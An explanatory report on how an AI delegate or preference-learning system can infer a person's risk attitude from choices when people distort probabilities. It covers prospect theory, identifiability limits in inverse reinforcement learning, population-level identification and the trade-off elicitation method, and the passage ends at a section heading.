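# Learning people's risk attitudes when they distort probabilities: what an AI system can infer from choices

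## Utility, probability weighting and loss aversion: the basic ideas

A person's risk attitude is how they choose when outcomes are uncertain, including how much they would pay to avoid a gamble, which long shots they take, and how heavily they weigh possible losses against possible gains. Decades of experiments in economics and psychology have found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight in their choices and large probabilities too little. Most people also dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. These findings matter for the design of any AI system that chooses on a person's behalf (a delegate), because it has to infer the person's risk attitude from their past choices.

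Suppose an AI assistant has access to a woman's financial records. She pays extra for home insurance with a low deductible, the part of a claim she must pay herself. She keeps most of her savings in bonds and buys a lottery ticket every week. She also owns a small share in a friend's company. There is a 5% chance that a larger firm will take over the company, in which case her share will pay $100,000. Otherwise it will pay nothing. Someone offers her $7,000 for the share, but the offer expires tonight and she can't be reached, so the assistant must decide whether to accept it.

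Her insurance and bonds suggest that she is cautious, but her lottery ticket suggests that she seeks risk. She may value a large prize highly because it would change her life. She may also give a small chance more weight than its probability, or believe that her chance of winning is better than it is. Any of these would explain the ticket, but they don't all give the same answer about the share. Can an AI system use choices like hers to separate how much a person values outcomes from how that person treats probabilities? If so, what should it do with the result? A system that tries to infer from people's choices which risks from AI they would accept faces the same problem.

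### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

The prevailing theory of rational choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. Its slogan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how good it is to the chooser. The value of an option is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

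EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The encyclopedia treats this as a normative theory of how people should choose, whereas classical economics has often used it to describe how they do choose. A delegate needs a description to interpret past choices and a norm to make the next one, and the same formula may not work for both.

Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, and they are offered a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The flip's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25. So $25 is their certainty equivalent for the flip, the sure amount they find exactly as good as the lottery. The average payout is $50, and the $25 difference measures their risk aversion. In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes entirely from utility curvature, the rate at which an extra dollar loses value as the person has more of them.

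Now suppose someone else values each extra dollar as much as the last but gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.25. This person values the flip at 0.25 × $100, which is again $25. The two people give the same answer for different reasons, and an observer who sees only that answer cannot tell which reason is behind it.

Curvature alone also doesn't easily explain some ordinary behaviour. Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, points out that people typically prefer a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. The first choice is risk seeking and the second is risk averse, though the odds and stakes are the same. Barberis calls this combination difficult to explain under expected utility. It is easy to explain if people give the 0.001 chance a weight greater than 0.001.

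### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built a model around that idea. Cumulative prospect theory departs from expected utility in two places. People value gains and losses from a reference point, often the status quo, instead of final wealth, and decision weights take the place of probabilities. The value function is a power function in two parts:

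v(x) = x^a for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses (x < 0)

When the exponent a is below 1, each additional dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. The function is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses, and this curvature produces caution for gains and risk seeking for losses. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2, losing $50 takes away twice as much value as winning $50 adds.

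A probability weighting function w(p) turns a stated probability into its weight in the choice. It runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1 and always rises. Tversky and Kahneman used the form

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with one γ for gains and another for losses. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived an alternative from axioms about preference:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

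When the parameter equals 1, both formulas reduce to w(p) = p, the expected utility case. When it is below 1 and within the range that experiments find, both give an inverse-S curve, which is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in the middle. The rationale is diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability has less impact the further it is from the nearer of two natural boundaries, impossibility and certainty. For example, raising a chance of winning from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, affects people more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4.

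Likelihood sensitivity is how strongly the weights respond to changes in probability, and low sensitivity flattens the middle of the curve. Elevation is how high the curve lies overall; for gains, a high curve suggests optimism and a low one pessimism. The one-parameter formulas can't vary these two features independently. For example, Prelec's curve must cross the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the value of α. His two-parameter version, exp(−β(−ln p)^α), lets the crossing point move.

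For a lottery with more than one outcome, the weights depend on how the outcomes rank. If a lottery pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller gain y, its value is

V = w(p)v(x) + (1 − w(p))v(y)

When both outcomes are gains, the better one's weight is its transformed probability, and the other's weight is 1 minus that. When both are losses, the same rule applies starting with the worse one. When one is a gain and the other a loss, each outcome's weight is its transformed probability, with separate curves for gains and losses, so the two weights need not add up to 1.

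Without ranking outcomes, the model can value a lottery below its worst outcome. Suppose a lottery pays $101 with a 25% chance and $100 with a 75% chance. The 1992 estimates for gains give w(0.25) ≈ 0.29 and w(0.75) ≈ 0.57, which sum to 0.86. Weighting each probability separately would therefore make the lottery worth less than a sure $100. Rank-based weights are 0.29 for $101 and 0.71 for $100, which sum to 1, so the lottery is worth more than a sure $100.

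Tversky and Kahneman estimated the model from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each tested in three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a lottery next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second, finer list of amounts narrowed the range in which the student switched, and the midpoint of that range served as the certainty equivalent, so no student had to name a price. The median estimates were 0.88 for the value exponent for both gains and losses, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 and 0.69 for γ with gains and losses respectively. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports averages from 812 estimates that keep the same general shape. The table shows the formula's results with the 1992 medians beside those of Prelec's function at α = 0.65, a value he used for illustration.

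| Stated probability | Weight, gains (γ = 0.61) | Weight, losses (γ = 0.69) | Prelec (α = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A 1% chance of a gain thus gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets about 91%. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds nearly nine percentage points of weight.

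The figures in the top row may be unreliable. The two formulas nearly agree for probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95, the range in which Tversky and Kahneman said theirs fit well, but at one in a million they differ by a factor of about eighteen for gains. Extrapolating from ordinary choices to very rare events therefore depends at least as much on the choice of formula as on the data. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

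Loss aversion shows up in lotteries that mix gains and losses. The students considered a coin flip that would cost them $100 on one side, and the median prize they required on the other was $202. The ratio of these amounts is about 2, but it is not a direct estimate of λ, because under the full model the required prize also depends on the exponent and both weighting curves. Combining the four median parameters gives a prize of about $274. This doesn't contradict the students' answers, since medians taken one parameter at a time need not describe any actual student. For the same reason, it is risky to construct a typical person from published averages and give those parameters to a delegate.

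### The fourfold pattern

Weighting and curvature together produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People are risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, illustrated the pattern with four certainty equivalents from the 1992 experiment (third column below). The fourth column shows those implied by the median parameters.

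| Lottery | Average outcome | Median certainty equivalent | Implied by the median parameters | Exponent if weights equalled probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | 1.52 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | 0.21 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | 1.19 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | 0.29 |

The mechanism is the same in all four rows. Overweighting a small chance makes a prize more attractive and an accident more frightening. Underweighting a large chance makes a probable win less attractive and a probable loss more bearable than a sure one. The curvature of the utility function reinforces the effect of weighting when chances are high and opposes it when they are low. For the 5% chance of $100, an exponent of 0.88 gives a certainty equivalent of about $3.30 without weighting and $10 with it.

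The last column gives the exponent of the utility function that would explain each answer if people followed expected utility, with every decision weight equal to the stated probability. An observer who assumed this would conclude from the first row that people love risk, because each extra dollar is worth more to them than the last, and from the second row that the same people are extremely cautious. No single power function fits both answers. Tversky and Wakker argue more generally that the utility function for money cannot account for the pattern, because it arises over a wide range of payoffs.

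Of the 25 students, 22 individually showed the whole pattern. It also holds when the stakes are high. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students in the high-payoff condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Their average cash equivalent for a 5% chance was still three times its expected value.

Individual answers were much noisier than the overall pattern. When students met the same lottery again in a later session, their two certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. A student's caution about likely gains was almost unrelated to the same student's caution about unlikely losses (a correlation of 0.05). Students who were more averse to small chances of loss tended to be somewhat keener on small chances of gain (a correlation in risk aversion of −0.23). Tversky and Kahneman concluded that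 there is no general trait of risk aversion. So the assistant in the opening example should not infer from the low deductible that the person who chose it dislikes long shots, since the choice is, if anything, faint evidence that they like them.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong weights

Outside the laboratory, where no experimenter states the odds, people have to estimate them and may get them wrong. The effect can look much like that of probability weighting, in which a person may judge a probability correctly but give it a different weight when deciding. *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (Wakker, 2004) gives the example of a 0.001 chance that receives a decision weight of 0.01. The person does not necessarily overestimate the chance tenfold, and may know that it is 0.001.

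Barberis describes how the two add up. A person faces an event whose true probability is 0.001, judges it to be 0.002, and then gives it more weight in the decision than even 0.002 would justify. With the 1992 curve for gains, w(0.002) is about 0.022. Had the person known the true figure, the weight would have been w(0.001), or about 0.014. Correcting the belief removes roughly a third of the weight and leaves it far above 0.001. (These probabilities lie below the range where the formula fits well, so the proportions are only illustrative.)

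Tversky and Fox (1995), in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, extended probability weighting from stated odds to events whose odds nobody has stated, and the two steps became a formula:

W(event) = w(judged probability of the event)

Here W is the event's weight in the choice and w is the same weighting function as before. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, used this two-stage model to predict choices. They asked people how probable various events were and separately estimated the weighting function from choices with known odds.

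Professional options traders can distort probabilities when they judge them without distorting them further when they weight them. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights* (Fox, Rogers and Tversky, 1996), traders priced lotteries with known odds at their expected value, so their prices showed no visible probability weighting. The same traders' prices for bets on future stock values violated expected utility in the way prospect theory predicts, with the largest effects near impossibility and near certainty. Fox and colleagues traced this to the traders' beliefs. Judged probabilities are often subadditive, meaning that the probabilities people assign to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole. An observer who saw only the stock bets would have found the familiar inverse-S and could easily have attributed it to w.

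The two-stage model has a weakness, which Wakker examines using a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Suppose an analyst infers their beliefs about each colour in the second urn by finding the known probability of winning that they consider equally good to bet on. That probability is below one half for both red and black. These can't both be their beliefs, because one of the two colours must be drawn and the probabilities must therefore add to one. The inferred probabilities partly reflect a dislike of that source of uncertainty, and Wakker allows that the model may need a third stage to account for it.

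The distinction affects what an assistant can correct when it acts for someone. If the woman in the example thinks a takeover has a 20% chance and the assistant has good evidence for 5%, the assistant can use 5% without overriding anything she wants. Correcting her probability weighting is harder to justify. Barberis writes that overestimating a probability is a mistake, but that it is less clear whether overweighting one is. Later experiments have tried to settle this question.

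### Three meanings of a "true" risk attitude

Saying that an AI system should learn a person's true risk attitude doesn't specify which of utility, probability weighting and loss aversion count as part of that attitude. The literature contains at least three answers.

One view is that only utility curvature counts as a person's risk attitude. The weighting function then describes how people respond to lotteries, and an adviser should remove its effect before advising them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) take a similar approach in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*. Decision analysts have usually assumed expected utility both when measuring people's utilities and when calculating the best decision. Bleichrodt and colleagues object to the first use because people violate the theory, which biases the measured utilities. They propose correcting the utilities with prospect theory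 and then applying expected utility to the corrected figures when the analyst cannot work through the biases with the person, which is roughly the assistant's situation.

A broader meaning of risk attitude includes both utility curvature and probability weighting. Tversky and Wakker call the part captured by decision weights "chance attitude", and in their account it and utility jointly determine preferences. On this reading, a person who pays extra for certainty cares about certainty, and a delegate that ignores this is not following that person's preferences.

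The remaining answer relies on what the person would endorse on reflection, rather than on their choices, once they had seen how they weight probabilities and what follows from it. Tversky and Kahneman explicitly offered their theory as descriptive, not normative, so we cannot use it to determine what the person would endorse. It is also not obvious that reflection would lead everyone back to expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

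Loss aversion is hard to classify as any of these. In the formula, λ is part of the value function, which suggests that loss aversion belongs with utility. But its effect depends on the reference point, which a change of wording can move without changing any outcome.

In the case of the share in the friend's company, the assistant's decision depends on which of these meanings it uses. Suppose the woman has the median parameters from 1992, and that parameters estimated from lotteries of a few hundred dollars also hold for $100,000, which is a generous assumption. If only the curvature of her utility function counts, the share is worth about $3,300 to her, and the assistant should take the $7,000. If her probability weighting counts too, the share is worth about $10,000, and the assistant should refuse. The assistant can't tell from her records what she would say on reflection.

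### Learning values from choices

Preference learning is the most common way for an AI system to pick up what people value. The system sees pairs of options and which one the person chose, and it fits a reward function r, a score for each option, that makes those choices as probable as possible. Most versions use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

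Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, and a one-point lead gives A a chance of about 73%. Only differences in score matter. The formula allows only for random slips, which become more frequent as the options get closer in value. Probability weighting is systematic, so more data will not average it away. When the options are lotteries, a system that scores each lottery as a whole can reproduce the person's choices, including the effects of weighting, without learning why they made them. A system that scores outcomes and averages their scores using the stated probabilities will, like the imaginary observer in the table above, wrongly attribute the effects of weighting to how much the person values the outcomes.

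Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour, rather than side-by-side comparisons, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. The system must assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions, usually that the agent maximises expected reward, perhaps with some noise. Suppose a traveller is only just willing to wait an extra 30 minutes at the airport to remove a 1% chance of missing a flight. Under the usual assumption, the system divides 30 minutes by 0.01 and infers that missing the flight is as bad as 50 hours of waiting. If the traveller in fact gives that chance a weight of 0.04, as the 1992 curve for losses implies, the right figure is about twelve and a half hours.

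## Theory: what choices alone can and cannot reveal

The system in the airport example could cut its estimate from 50 hours to 12.5 only because the example supplied the traveller's weight for a 1% chance. Normally a system has to learn both the weights and the values from the same choices. Preferences are identified if enough data of a given kind would single out one set of them. Some natural kinds of data can't do this, however much the system collects.

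### One prize or nothing

Consider lotteries that pay a gain x with probability p and otherwise nothing. If u is the person's utility for gains, with u(0) = 0, prospect theory values such a lottery at w(p)u(x). The person prefers a chance p of x to a chance q of y when

w(p)u(x) > w(q)u(y)

Both sides are positive, so raising them to the same power k > 0 preserves the inequality:

w(p)ᵏu(x)ᵏ > w(q)ᵏu(y)ᵏ

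A person with the functions wᵏ and uᵏ therefore makes the same choices as a person with w and u. The function wᵏ is also a valid weighting function, since it still runs from 0 to 1 and always rises. An observer who sees only choices between single-prize lotteries can't determine k or the unit of utility, but can determine everything else about the two functions. This is because the logarithm of a lottery's value is ln w(p) + ln u(x), and a complete set of choices fixes these two terms up to a common multiplier, which is k.

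The two people who each valued a coin flip for $100 at $25, here called Ann and Ben, are an example. Ann's caution comes entirely from the curvature of her utility function (u = √x and w(p) = p), and Ben's comes entirely from probability weighting (u = x and w(p) = p²). Ben's functions are the squares of Ann's, so both value a chance p of winning $x at exactly $p²x. They agree about every lottery with a single prize, such as a 10% chance of $1,000, which both value at $10.

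Now suppose a delegate must choose between the coin flip and a sure $30. Ann and Ben would both take the $30. A delegate that copies their choices would too, without needing to know k. But a delegate that regards probability weighting as an error, and removes it before choosing, would take the $30 for Ann, because √30 ≈ 5.5 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5, and the gamble for Ben, because 0.5 × 100 = 50 is more than 30. If it has seen only single-prize choices, it can't determine whether it is choosing for Ann or for Ben.

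Many everyday decisions have this structure, including the lottery ticket and the share in the friend's company. Questions of the form "benefit with probability p, otherwise nothing changes" have it too, and they are a natural way to ask people about a risky new technology. The answers can predict other answers of the same kind, but they can't show how much of a person's caution comes from how they value the benefit rather than how they weigh its probability.

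Single-prize choices do reveal something about weighting. Prelec describes a person who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by 500,000. If w is a power of p, as it is for both Ann and Ben, this leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged, so the preference cannot reverse. A reversal therefore rules out expected utility, where w(p) = p, whatever the shape of the utility function.

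Combining Prelec's two-parameter weighting function with a power utility function xᵃ shows how much these data can reveal. The certainty equivalent of a single-prize lottery is then

c = x · exp(−(β/a)(−ln p)^α)

The data can determine α, which governs how the weighting curve bends, but they can determine β and a only as the ratio β/a. For example, if Ann has β = 1 and a = 0.5, Ben has β = 2 and a = 1, and both have α = 1, the data cannot distinguish between them because β/a is 2 for both.

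Using the one-parameter version, which sets β to 1, only appears to solve the problem. Fitted to Ben's choices, it gives α = 1 and a = 0.5. These values fit perfectly, but they are Ann's. All the information about curvature came from the analyst's choice of formula, so a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

### What a second prize adds

A further choice, between a sure $58 and a lottery that pays $100 with a 50% chance and $36 otherwise, would tell Ann and Ben apart. Ann's expected utility from the lottery is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so it is worth $64 to her and she would refuse the $58. Ben gives the $100 a weight of 0.25 and the $36 the remaining 0.75, so the lottery is worth 25 + 27 = $52 to him and he would accept the $58.

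The second prize helps because it makes the lottery's value a sum of two terms. Raising each term to a power and then adding is different from adding and then raising the total, so the transformation that turned Ann into Ben no longer preserves all choices. More generally, under the axioms that Prelec assumes for full cumulative prospect theory, a complete set of preferences over lotteries fixes the weighting functions uniquely and the value function up to its unit. Laboratory methods for separating utility from weighting use questions that rely on this result.

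Having two outcomes is not sufficient, though. Suppose a person can accept or decline a bet that wins G with probability p and otherwise loses L. With w⁺ and w⁻ as the weighting functions for gains and losses, they accept when

w⁺(p)u(G) > λw⁻(1 − p)u(L)

Both sides are again single positive products, so raising them to the power k changes no decision, but it does change loss aversion from λ to λᵏ. Suppose Ann has λ = 1.5, Ben has λ = 2.25, and each applies their own u and w to losses as well as gains. Both will demand a prize of $225 before risking $100 on a coin flip, and they will agree on every other bet of this kind. So asking people whether they would accept a technology that brings a given benefit with one probability and a given harm otherwise doesn't determine k or the size of loss aversion. λ also can't be inferred from choices among lotteries with only gains, where it doesn't appear,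 or among lotteries with only losses, where it multiplies every option equally.

### Inferring a reward without assuming how people choose

This report has so far assumed that prospect theory describes how people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. Their observer has perfect data because it knows the person's complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, the procedure, including any biases, that turns those wants into actions. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy.

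The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out. The proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.

This leaves an AI system with no safe way to act on its observations. Regret is the difference between the highest reward a system could have obtained and the reward it got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with those observations makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

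When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the same preference, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs the policy anyway. In another, the person wants only to perform the actions they do perform. A short program can construct either explanation from the policy. Any compatible pair of planner and reward must contain the information needed to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than these.

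Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. We can reverse both parts of any account of a person, so that they want the opposite and choose as badly as possible for getting it. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and the length of the program hardly changes. For example, it would explain a woman's decision to insure her house by saying that she wants to be ruined but chooses very badly for that goal.

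Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account must specify the size of every bias in every situation, and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument is not very strong, because human behaviour is itself complicated, and an account with realistic wants and biases might be the shortest way to produce it. The result about reversed explanations doesn't rely on the conjecture. A strict rule of picking the shorter program might still choose the sensible version over the reversed one, but the choice would depend on details of the programming language.

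According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs normative assumptions that observation can't supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. In one of the paper's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his is better. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

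### What remains open within prospect theory

An observer who assumes cumulative prospect theory makes several normative assumptions. One is that people prefer more money to less, which rules out the explanation that a person wants less money but consistently chooses against that preference. Another is that choices depend on the value of outcomes, which rules out the explanation that the person wants nothing. Given enough lotteries of the right kind, only one value function and one pair of weighting functions then fit the choices. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, the process that turns preferences into choices.

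The theorem matters again when the observer interprets the estimated functions. Suppose the observer has used the lottery with a second prize to establish that Ben weights p as p². Perhaps Ben wants money in proportion to its amount, and his planner distorts probabilities. Or perhaps his planner works perfectly, and he also wants certainty itself, so his reward function has to score whole lotteries instead of amounts of money. Both accounts predict the same choice from every possible set of lotteries. They correspond to two of the meanings of a "true" risk attitude, and choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

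People do not agree on that assumption. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet they prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each side, so someone who maximizes expected utility would not switch. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer could ask Ben which account of him is right, but his reply might depend on what he had just heard.

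Assuming a model therefore solves much of the estimation problem but leaves part of the interpretation problem unsolved. It also introduces the possibility that the model is wrong.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity about a person's reward function from error in the observer's model of how the person chooses. A reward function is only partially identifiable if other reward functions would lead to the same behaviour even when that model is correct. The model is misspecified if the person doesn't choose in the way it assumes.

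Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but this ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Many algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often, much as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If that model is correct, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, so an AI system can optimise any of them. A perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals only which policy they like best, because they make no mistakes whose frequency would show how the alternatives compare.

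The ambiguity can be harmful even when the observer knows the form of a person's bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people whose preferences change as time passes. In its example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally cannot infer enough about such people's rewards from their behaviour to determine the best policy, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

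That result is about time, and it assumes that the observer watches behaviour in one fixed environment. An experimenter who can choose which lotteries to offer can learn more, as the question with the $36 prize showed. But an assistant reading someone's financial records has only the choices the person happened to face.

Misspecification can do more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the true and the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). For a very wide class of models, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities, the chances with which actions lead to outcomes, cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of an observer who is even slightly wrong about how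 fast the person discounts the future.

For example, suppose an action leads to a rare outcome with probability 0.01 and a common one with probability 0.99. Adding 99 points to the reward for the rare outcome and subtracting 1 point from the reward for the common one leaves the expected reward unchanged, so an observer who assumes these probabilities cannot detect the difference. But if the correct figure for the rare outcome is 0.011, the change is worth 0.1 points. Adding 99 million points and subtracting 1 million would be equally undetectable, so the error has no upper limit. An observer who ignores probability weighting makes this type of error, as in the airport example.

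These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions may remove some of these cases, provided the true reward function stays in the set. For example, requiring utility to be a smooth, rising function of money rules out adding 99 million points to a single outcome. Some mistakes are also harmless, including a wrong assumption about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are. Skalse and Abate's longer paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors. Probability weighting is therefore worth including in the model even if the formula is only approximately right.

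How good the approximation must be depends on the probabilities involved. If a small sure loss is the most someone will accept to remove a chance p of some harm, then, as in the airport example, the harm is 1/w(p) times as bad as the loss. The table shows this ratio under expected utility, the 1992 curve for losses and Prelec's function at α = 0.65.

| Chance of harm removed | Expected utility | 1992 curve | Prelec's function |
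|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times the cost | 9.0 times | 7.7 times |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 times | about 14,000 times | about 250 times |

Either form of weighting removes most of the error at 5%, but the two curves diverge at one in a million, where their results differ by a factor of more than fifty. The problem with small errors that the theorems identify is therefore most serious for rare catastrophes, even when the observer has the right family of models.

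### Recovering preferences from a population

A developer may have a few answers from each of many people instead of many answers from one person. The data are then choice frequencies, such as the 70% of people who preferred one lottery to another. The question is whether these frequencies determine how preferences are distributed in the population, such as how many people are like Ann and how many are like Ben.

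Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone follows expected utility, only one distribution of preferences can produce a given complete set of choice frequencies. In *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2026) asked whether this extends to people who violate expected utility, and found that it does for disappointment aversion, a model with one additional parameter. In this model, people compare each outcome with the overall value of the lottery and, if they are averse to disappointment, discount the amount by which a good outcome exceeds that value. Complete choice frequencies then reveal the joint distribution of utility and attitude to disappointment.

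For broader classes of preferences, choice frequencies may not reveal how preferences are distributed in a population. Lin's counterexample is roughly this. Suppose everyone agrees on which lotteries are better than a sure $50 (the good ones) and which are worse (the poor ones). In one town, half the people are cautious about all lotteries and half are bold about all of them. In another, half are cautious about good lotteries and bold about poor ones, and the other half are the reverse. When a question offers two good lotteries or two poor ones, half of each town makes the cautious choice. When it offers one of each, everyone chooses the good one. The two towns therefore make each choice equally often on every question, even though no one in the first has the same preferences as anyone in the second.

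It is hard to predict which kinds of preferences can be identified from choice frequencies. In weighted expected utility, each prize has a weight as well as a utility. Lin proves that frequencies identify the distribution of these preferences when there are three possible money prizes, but not when there are four or more. So having few parameters doesn't guarantee that a model can be identified. Lin's theorems don't cover cumulative prospect theory. But the common-power result shows that single-prize questions alone can't identify the distribution of preferences under that theory, because a town of Anns and a town of Bens would answer all such questions identically.

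Choice frequencies can also fail to show whether anyone follows expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) constructs a population whose choice frequencies fit expected utility perfectly, although no member obeys it. The members disagree even about which prizes are better, so the example doesn't carry over directly to money.

The same person may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that choice frequencies can't test expected utility without some model of this randomness. Suppose 80% of people choose a sure prize over a larger risky one, but only 55% choose the smaller prize when both probabilities of winning are reduced by the same factor. Some of them may be violating expected utility, or all of them may obey it but make more mistakes on the second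 question, where the options are closer in value.

Recording which person gave which answers can recover information that the choice frequencies lose. In the two-town example, half of the first town chooses cautiously both when the lotteries are good and when they are poor, while nobody in the second town does. Lin shows that for weighted utility with three prizes, linked answers to three questions, each a choice between two lotteries, are enough to recover the whole distribution. A developer who stores only the percentage choosing each option discards this information, and asking more people the same questions won't recover it.

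## Laboratory methods that measure utility and weighting separately

An observer can use a choice that involves a two-prize lottery to distinguish Ann from Ben, but each answer depends on the person's utility and weighting functions, both of which are unknown to the observer. Economists have therefore designed sequences of questions in which one of these unknowns cancels out, so they can measure the other without assuming a formula for either.

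### The trade-off method

In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, introduced the trade-off method. The experimenter fixes a probability p, two reference amounts r and R, with R the larger, and a starting amount x₀ above both. The procedure is then:

1. Find the amount x₁ that makes "x₁ with probability p, otherwise r" exactly as good to the person as "x₀ with probability p, otherwise R".
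2. Put x₁ in the place of x₀ and find the amount x₂ that makes the two lotteries equally good again.
3. Repeat until the amounts cover the range of interest.

In every question the person gives up the difference between R and r if one thing happens, and names the compensation they need if the other happens. Under prospect theory, the first answer implies

w(p)u(x₁) + (1 − w(p))u(r) = w(p)u(x₀) + (1 − w(p))u(R)

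which rearranges to

w(p)[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w(p))[u(R) − u(r)]

The second answer gives

w(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − w(p))[u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal and w(p) cancels:

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

The amounts x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are therefore equally spaced in utility. If the monetary gaps between them widen, extra money is adding less and less utility. The weight w(p) affects the size of the utility steps, but not whether they are equal.

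The experimenter doesn't need to know the probability p. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the questions can instead use an event such as "surgery will succeed", or just the word "probably", as long as the person gives it the same weight in every question. Any mistaken belief about how likely the event is then cancels out, along with any distortion in how the person weights it.

### From equal steps to decision weights

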